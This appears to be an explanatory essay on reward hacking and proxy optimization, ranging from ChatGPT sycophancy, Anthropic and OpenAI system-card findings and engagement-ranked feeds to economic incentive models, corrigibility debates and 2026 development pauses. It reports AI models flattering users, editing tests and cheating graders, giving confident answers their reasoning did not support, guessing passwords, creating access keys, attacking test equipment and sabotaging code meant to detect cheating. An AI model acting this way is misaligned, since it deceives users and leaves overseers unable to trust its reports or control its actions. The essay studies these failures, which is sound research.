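Companies and governments already optimize user ratings, test results, clicks and waiting times, and when something goes wrong they must choose a remedy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses remedies that improve the reward separately from those that restrain optimization. Real cases show which kind organizations choose, but rarely how well the other kind would have worked, because nobody held the proxy fixed and varied the optimization pressure. These cases are also a biased sample, since unnoticed failures go unrecorded.

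### User ratings in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of those models, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

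The ratings were informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including the ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how a moderate shift in them could matter. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more likely.

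OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent the sycophancy. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

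OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This emergency rollback undid all the extra optimization. OpenAI also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases even when its metrics looked good.

OpenAI's longer-term remedy was to change the proxy. When training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

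This suggests that developers can greatly reduce a fault once they have identified it and learned to score it. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, the figures may also make the new model look somewhat better than it is.

A small error in a reward can affect more than the behaviour it was meant to train. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the reward for its style accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. A feedback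 loop in training then spread the habit to ChatGPT's other styles.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees soon noticed the same habit in the new model. Developers who correct a reward may therefore still have to remove its effects from existing models and data.

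### Cheating in real training environments

The goblin habit is harmless, but a model can also learn worse ones from a faulty reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested this with real training environments. Each environment pairs a task with a program that scores the model's work. They described the results in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

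Researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude and knew to be exploitable. The true objective was a working program, and the proxy was a report that all tests had passed. One trick was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so the scoring program recorded a pass without completing the tests.

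At about the point when the model learned to cheat on tests, it began to misbehave in situations where such cheating wasn't possible. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time, though nothing in the training had rewarded either behaviour.

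Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained on tasks where it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better. They included making the safety training more varied and preventing the model from cheating during training, which keeps the proxy closer to the true objective.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The new instructions matched the behaviour that training already rewarded, so a model that cheated was no longer learning to disobey. The score and the amount of optimization stayed the same.

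The environments were real, but the researchers selected vulnerable ones and taught the model how to exploit them, so the percentages don't estimate how often Anthropic's released models misbehave. Still, they show that a poor proxy in one kind of task can cause problems beyond bad work on that task, a possibility that the earlier models of proxy error leave out.

### Rates of cheating in newer models

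A narrower version of the same problem appeared in the ordinary training of a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks opened on a login page but gave the model no valid password. It could earn the reward only by getting past the page, so training favoured guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys.

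Anthropic then tested the behaviour in computer environments that hadn't shown this flaw. Mythos 5.1 and all of Anthropic's other released models tried to guess passwords in every run. Mythos 5.1 also took more serious steps in about 20 per cent of runs. In tests for other kinds of cheating on unfamiliar computer tasks, it cheated about 15 per cent of the time.

Anthropic responded mainly by repairing the proxy. It examined every computer-use environment and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It took these out of future training runs until it could improve them, and added environments designed to discourage cheating. Removing the flawed environments from later runs couldn't undo what Mythos 5.1 had already learned.

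Testers had missed the loopholes partly because they had checked the environments with older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the tricks. They also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving their methods. An unchanged environment can therefore be a good proxy for one model but a bad one for its successor. Larger networks similarly found new exploits in the simulations by Pan and colleagues. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these tricks when given much more computing time and better prompts.

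Successful cheating was rare in coding environments. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 per cent of training episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for the earlier models. Attempts were far more common. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Success seems to be rare mainly because the environments don't reward most attempts, and much less because the models refrain from trying.

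These counts also include only cheating that an automated classifier recognized. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a broader automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers its own reasoning didn't support. On a cube-folding puzzle, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the answer to such puzzles is usually B, then gave the user a geometrical analysis it had never carried out. It also sometimes edited tests to make them pass or tailored its work to what it guessed the grading criteria were. Anthropic gave no rates for these behaviours.

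Cheating is especially likely to raise a system's score when a task is impossible, because honest work then scores nothing. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 and 37.5 per cent, respectively.

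OpenAI had changed the reward for this situation when it trained GPT-5. It gave the model tasks with missing tools, missing information or insurmountable obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. The table compares the resulting model with o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
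| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

Penalizing cheating in training may also reduce it on tasks that weren't part of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made of very hard computer security problems. The model was supposed to break into a target system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted another copy in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but off limits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately. Its training had penalized cheating on other tasks but hadn't included this kind of trap.

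In another test, models encountered a warning, such as a denied request for access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that a rate of zero in one test doesn't prove that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere. The model may also have recognized during some tests that it was being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that the testing organization Apollo found more of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra and therefore regarded low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as weak evidence.

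Neither company published how much optimization each model received. Newer models probably got more, and if so, better rewards and environments have more than offset the extra pressure on these measures. But the companies also changed the models' size, data and safety training, so outsiders can't separate the causes.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's ranking algorithm optimized a different kind of proxy, predicted engagement. In 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it, and used the predictions to choose what to show. Users may engage with tweets they don't want more of. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the difference between what users engage with and what they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They published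 their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order. The chronological feed serves as the base policy because it reflects people's choice of accounts without further optimization.

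| Measure | Effect of the algorithm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political topics | −0.18 |

The algorithm only slightly changed how well the feed matched what people wanted. If ratings followed a normal distribution, users would rate a political tweet chosen by the algorithm above a chronological one about 45 times in 100, and a tweet on any topic 52 times in 100. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Judged by users' ratings, optimizing engagement made political content worse than in the chronological feed and the feed as a whole very slightly better, so a company that monitored only average satisfaction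 would have missed the harm to political content.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a change of proxy. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and selected the ten that person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because the change removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common.

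Whether this is an improvement depends on the true objective. It gives readers more of what they want, but may disappoint someone who also cares about how citizens regard their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side.

The simulation applied very little optimization pressure, since choosing ten tweets out of twenty keeps the top half. We can't predict from it what would happen if a platform searched millions of posts for the ones people say they want, or if writers learned to produce them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured reactions at one time, not lasting changes in attitude.

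### How strongly to reward people

Employers faced the choice between better measures and weaker incentives long before AI developers did. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how strongly to reward a measurable duty when the same worker also has a duty that nobody can measure. If the two compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the other. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, their result for two duties is

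best payment per unit of measured work = its value − (units of unmeasured work it displaces × their value)

Suppose an hour of exam preparation is worth 1 point to a school and displaces half an hour of open-ended discussion. The best payment for an hour of preparation is 0.5 if an hour of discussion is also worth 1 point, but zero if it is worth 2, in which case the school should pay a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom gave this as one reason employers so often pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the job.

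The argument assumes that the worker does some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. If a teacher never held discussions voluntarily, incentives could not displace them. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the job, a remedy that leaves the measure unchanged. One person can do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, while another does the rest for a salary.

In George Baker's model, the best strength of an incentive depends on the quality of the measure. Baker introduced the approach in 1992 and gave it a geometrical form in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Let f list how much a unit of effort on each activity adds to the true objective, and let g list how much it adds to the measure. The worker is paid b for each point on the measure, and effort a on any activity costs the worker a²/2.

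The worker increases each activity until another unit would cost as much as it earns, so effort on each activity equals b times its entry in g. The total benefit, after subtracting the cost of effort, is then

benefit = b × |f| × |g| × cos θ − b² × |g|² / 2

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. The benefit is greatest at

best b = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

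Cos θ is 1 when the measure is perfectly aligned with the goal and 0 when the two are unrelated. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule similarly allows more optimization when the angle is smaller.

Suppose each unit of effort spent explaining adds 1 to pupils' understanding, while drilling old papers adds nothing. On an exam with new problems each year, a unit of explaining raises scores by 0.8 points and a unit of drilling raises them by 0.6. On an exam that recycles old questions, explaining raises scores by 0.2 and drilling by 0.98. Both measures have length 1, so the best b is 0.8 for the first exam and 0.2 for the second.

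| Exam | Incentive (b) | Explaining | Drilling | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Recycled questions | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Recycled questions | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.78 | −0.16 |

In this model, a school that rewards marks on the recycled exam too strongly can avoid a loss by weakening the incentive, but the incentive then brings almost no benefit. Replacing the exam makes the best incentive four times as strong and its benefit sixteen times as large, so a strong incentive is worthwhile only with a better measure.

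For a given measure, as the incentive gets stronger, the benefit rises, peaks and returns to zero at twice the best incentive. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape to best-of-n. In Baker's example, pupils' understanding keeps increasing with the incentive, and the benefit eventually falls because of the growing cost of wasted effort, whereas in the experiments with language models the true objective fell. Baker also assumes that the employer knows the angle and that workers never discover a new way to raise the measure.

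### Waiting times in English hospitals

Starting in the early 2000s, the British government put hospital managers in England under heavy pressure to reduce waiting times. It published ratings of their hospitals, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. One target was for emergency patients to go home or move to a hospital bed within four hours. Bevan and Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the share who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

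Part of the improvement was artificial. Some departments brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured them. Some patients had to wait outside in ambulances because the four hours began only when they entered the building.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) examined the target's effect on patients. An unusual number of patients left the department just before the four hours were up, which suggests that doctors were responding to the target. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital beds, which is expensive. Yet the affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and their death rate was 14 per cent lower, which the researchers attribute mainly to the shorter waits. The target distorted medical decisions but still did considerable good, so evidence that people are gaming a measure isn't enough to conclude that they have passed the turning point.

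In 2010 the government reduced the pressure by lowering the required share of patients from 98 to 95 per cent. Hospitals faced rising demand and tighter budgets in the following years, so their later waiting times don't show the effect of the weaker target alone.

### Automated pollution monitors in China

China's switch to automatic air pollution monitors provides a cleaner test of a better measure. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality, but local authorities did much of the measuring and could underreport pollution. In the early 2010s, the government introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution immediately before and after each city's switch.

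Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent after the switch and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching jump in pollution, so the earlier reports had been too low. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected.

Cities switched on different dates, and the study compares the days before and after each switch, so the pressure on officials is unlikely to have changed at the same moment. This makes the study unusually good evidence that a better proxy reduces cheating under the same pressure. However, it measured honesty in reporting rather than improvement in air quality. China's pollution fell in later years, but the government was also restricting coal and closing factories.

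Officials could still cheat the new monitors. In 2016, Chinese authorities caught officials in Xi'an stuffing cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to lower its readings. This was harder than changing a number in a report, and it left physical evidence that an inspector could recognize.

Inspectors and local officials have roughly the same abilities, as do most people who design incentive schemes and those who exploit them. An AI system may find tricks that its overseers can't recognize, and these human cases offer little evidence about how well a better measure would work against such a system. Anthropic's computer-use environments are an early example of a gap in ability, because the models that checked them were weaker than the models that later trained in them.

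## Arguments about AI systems far more capable than today's

Nobody can yet run an experiment on an AI system that is far more capable than the people who oversee it. The best-of-n experiments stop at about 10 nats, and with more time the human judges could probably have found most of the mistakes they missed. Predictions about much stronger systems therefore depend on arguments, and people disagree about which of today's results will still hold.

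### Worley's argument from selection

In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), Gordon Worley argues that most plans for aligning AI with human values will fail under enough optimization pressure. Worley starts with the optimizer's curse, which is closely related to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a company that picks the project with the highest estimated return will usually earn less than it expected, even if its estimates are right on average.

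Most alignment plans have people build a system, observe whether it does what they want, and adjust it. But people can select only on what they observe, which is never exactly what they want. Worley therefore expects the two to diverge under strong enough selection, perhaps without anyone noticing. Asking for more careful human judgement doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to observe that judgement and select on it.

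Several commenters replied that being disappointed by the optimizer's curse is different from being worse off. In the earlier example with normal errors (s = 1), the best-scoring of 1,000 options falls 2.3 points short of its score on average, but it is still 2.3 points better than an option picked at random. One commenter imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better but can't estimate how good either one is. It can't be disappointed because it has no estimates for the results to fall short of, yet it makes the same choices as an AI that does estimate values. Any harm must therefore have another cause, such as a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

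Worley answered that errors can compound over many choices and affect many things people value, until people would have been better off without the system. Mild optimization reduces the bias without removing it, so Worley expects it to help only if it bounds the error.

Quantilizers partly meet this condition. For a single choice, a quantilizer's expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the base policy's, however cleverly the system ranks its options. Worley also doubts that such a weak optimizer would do much better than chance. How much better it does depends on the proxy, since a more accurate proxy justifies much stricter selection.

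Worley's pessimism also depends on the expectation that AI will improve too fast for people to notice and correct errors. A commenter thought that the first superhuman systems might level off far short of unlimited optimization, in which case keeping the error small would be enough.

### From imperfect training to a principled limit

Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a longer argument:

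1. Training never fully achieves its objective. The model can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the data are finite, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best available solution. None of these three errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out. For example, a vision model may learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves around them, then fail when an insect is somewhere else.
2. The objective is never exactly what the developer wants, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other.
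3. Strong optimization can turn these gaps into serious harm. Whether it does depends on how common very large errors are, which developers can't determine without a formal description of the true objective. The proxy leaves many things unconstrained, so harm is a plausible default.
4. Agents with almost any goal benefit from staying switched on, gaining resources and resisting correction. A capable enough agent with the wrong goal could therefore escape human control permanently.
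5. Nobody can locate in advance either the turning point or the level of capability at which control fails, so developers need a principled limit on optimization.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they don't show how large the gap is. In the two-feature world, optimizing a proxy with the wrong weights could still come close to the best result.

The mathematics does not fully support the third step. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only particular families of distributions. Heavy tails alone returned true value to the base policy's average, and it fell below that average only when errors depended on true value. To show that harm is the default, Maier and colleagues would need a reason to expect the worst outputs to have the largest errors. Persuasion might provide one, since a system that puts more effort into looking good has less left for being good.

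The last step assumes that if nobody can locate the turning point, nobody can usefully bound it. Engineers rarely know the exact load at which a bridge would collapse, but they can test the bridge and set a weight limit well below that load. Similarly, in the first quantilizer example, about 3,000 harmless outputs were enough to bound the expected harm without the developer having to find the turning point.

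Maier and colleagues' remedy is to stop optimizing early and leave a safety margin, which requires a bound like this. If developers know nothing about where the turning point is, they can't tell whether they have stopped before it, and the argument would rule out all optimization. Developers who have a bound may be able to raise it by using a better proxy.

Bounds based on measurement become impractical under very strong optimization. Suppose a developer wants plans so good that the base policy would produce one only once in a trillion tries. To keep the expected harm below 0.1, the base policy's rate of harm has to be below one in ten trillion. Confirming this would take about 30 trillion outputs, all harmless, and checking them at one per second would take almost a million years. Maier and colleagues are therefore right to doubt that tests on today's systems can certify the safety of a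 single leap to a far more capable system.

Developers could instead take many smaller steps and measure the proxy again after each one. The minimum amount of information that Marklund and colleagues derived also applies only to a proxy the designer fixes in advance.

### Using each system to improve the next proxy

If developers increase AI capabilities in steps, each proxy only has to work long enough to train a system that helps people build a better proxy. Someone who favours better proxies can therefore accept that every proxy eventually fails.

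Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect this to work in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An ordinary agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants would build successors that share its mistaken goal, but a corrigible one would try to build successors that understand the overseer better than it does, because it knows the overseer would want that.

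Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that systems which start close enough to what people want tend to move closer to it. He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because the sides of the ravine guide the walker back after a small misstep.

Getting close enough may not be very hard, because a system doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they want to be able to turn it off and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano also expects that recognizing a misleading plan is easier than inventing one, and that smarter systems will predict their overseers' wishes more accurately.

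Errors could stay small even if every generation of AI adds new ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation removes half of the error it inherits and adds 0.02 of its own. An initial error of 0.10 falls to 0.07, then to 0.055, and eventually settles at 0.04, so it stays within a finite bound, as Worley requires. Without any correction, it would reach 0.30 after ten generations.

This fails if new errors grow faster than people and AI systems can correct them. If the new error doubles each generation, because more capable systems face less familiar situations, the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.07, then rises to 0.075, 0.12 and 0.22. Correction may also get weaker. In simulations by Engels and colleagues, oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen grew.

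Hidden errors could be worse. If one tenth of the new error in the first example is hidden from overseers, nobody corrects that part. The visible error settles at 0.036, which looks reassuring, while the hidden error grows by 0.002 per generation and reaches 0.10 after fifty generations. Canale's planted backdoor was a hidden error of this kind.

Errors can also damage the process meant to correct them. One commenter compared a corrigible system to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can repair almost any fault in its software except one that stops it from receiving updates. Anthropic's experiment with exploitable coding environments gives some evidence that an AI system could develop a similar fault, since the model sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting its cheating. The researchers could greatly reduce this misbehaviour, but they knew what had caused it.

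Christiano accepts that a system that has learned to be corrigible may stop being corrigible in unfamiliar situations. He considers adversarial training the most plausible remedy, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic AI researcher, worries that a system could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsiders the principle of corrigibility with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasons, rather than a principle it consciously applies and might reinterpret. No experiment has settled this disagreement, because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

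A system can also have a reason to resist correction before it has fully learned what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) proposes a way to change almost any goal so that the agent accepts updates. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty, and it receives that amount when it accepts the update, so blocking gains it nothing. This removes one incentive to resist, but developers still have to make sure the agent learns the modified goal.

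*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the question of whether people's values have a basin like this too. If they do, a system that starts with a roughly correct understanding of those values could reach the ones people would endorse on reflection. One reply suggested that the basin might be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A small error in a narrow direction could then matter more than a large one elsewhere, so developers would have to know which kinds of error are dangerous as well as how large the errors are.

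### Agents that don't aim for a high score

People debating proxies often assume that a capable system will search for whatever its evaluator rates highest. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that developers don't have to build systems that do this.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about how hard she thinks he works, or about working hard itself. If he cares about what she thinks, he has a reason to fool her, and he gets better at it as he learns more about her. A son who cares about working hard has no such reason. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he walks away because he expects that staying would make him daydream during the lesson. He still plans ahead and compares his options, but he isn't looking for the plan that would get the highest possible rating, even from himself.

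An agent that searches every possible plan for the highest rating will find plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Turner thinks this is true even if the evaluator is a wise person who has reflected for a long time, so the objection applies to Christiano's approval-directed agents as well as to simpler proxies. Turner was about 90 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand such an agent, even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the agent.

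Part of the difference is how many plans the agent considers. As with the rare glitches, an agent that considers five plans will probably never encounter one that fools the evaluator, but one that considers 100,000 may well. To this extent, Turner's alternative is a form of mild optimization. But Turner also expects an agent that cares about the work itself to avoid looking for plans that would fool it, because it wouldn't expect such plans to lead to good work.

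Some critics reply that useful agents still need to search for highly rated plans. An agent that designs a new kind of reactor has no existing design to copy, and it can't learn by building thousands of reactors that fail. It has to predict how different designs would perform and choose the one that seems best. If its predictions contain errors, the search will favour designs whose performance it overestimates, even if the agent cares about building a good reactor.

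Turner accepts that an agent with good values can make such mistakes. The hardworking boy might ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, if he badly underestimated the danger. But Turner argues that the boy wouldn't deliberately search for ways to deceive himself. That should make very large errors less likely, although nobody has measured by how much.

Turner distinguishes between an agent that wants high scores and one whose values developed because training rewarded it with high scores. Only the first kind looks for ways to fool its evaluator, but a flawed score can still teach the second kind the wrong values. Developers who adopted Turner's approach and trained the second kind would therefore still need good proxies during training.

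They would also need to know which kind of agent they had produced. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues what an AI grader would rate highly, which suggests that current training sometimes produces the first kind. However, behaviour alone is weak evidence about a system's goals.

### Whether developers can keep to a limit

Even a well-chosen limit helps only while developers keep to it. Suppose a company uses a quantilizer and repeatedly reduces q by 10 per cent to get better results. Each reduction raises the largest possible expected harm by about 11 per cent, which may seem acceptable. After 22 reductions, that harm is about ten times as large as at the start, even though no single reduction looked reckless. One reader raised the same worry about Gillen's soft optimization.

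Competition makes it harder to limit optimization. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. If each company gains by relaxing its limit whatever the others do, all may relax their limits, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept them. Shared rules could change this if companies can check whether their rivals follow them.

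Events in 2026 began to test whether companies would keep voluntary limits. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) reported in July, after a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, that some experts thought the company might already have crossed that threshold.

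In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

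OpenAI also improved its proxies, the reward models, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably. It expanded its monitoring too, which required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A safety measure that continually uses that much computing power may be harder to maintain than a short pause.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards it introduced afterwards. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI eventually wants a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence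 like those used in aviation, with permission to continue depending on the quality of the evidence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

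The effect of a waiting period may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

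Critics wanted a much larger slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic's commitment to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

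At the end of November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI didn't specify the first threshold. Downes (2026) objected in *People must remain in control of the future* that limits that keep changing are not limits. That may be too harsh, because requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards could stop development if the standard were strict and someone independent enforced it.

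A law could provide that enforcement. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Most of these measures limit the growth of capabilities rather than the optimization pressure on a particular proxy. A company could wait 90 days, then train its next model against the same flawed reward as hard as before. It could also limit optimization against that reward without delaying its next model. OpenAI's pauses interrupted optimization, but they didn't determine how far it could safely go once training resumed.

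Slower growth in capabilities can still help, because more capable models find exploits that earlier ones missed. It keeps each proxy useful for longer and gives developers more time to improve it. With a few more months before a training run, for example, Anthropic might have found the flaws in its computer-use environments before a model learned to exploit them.
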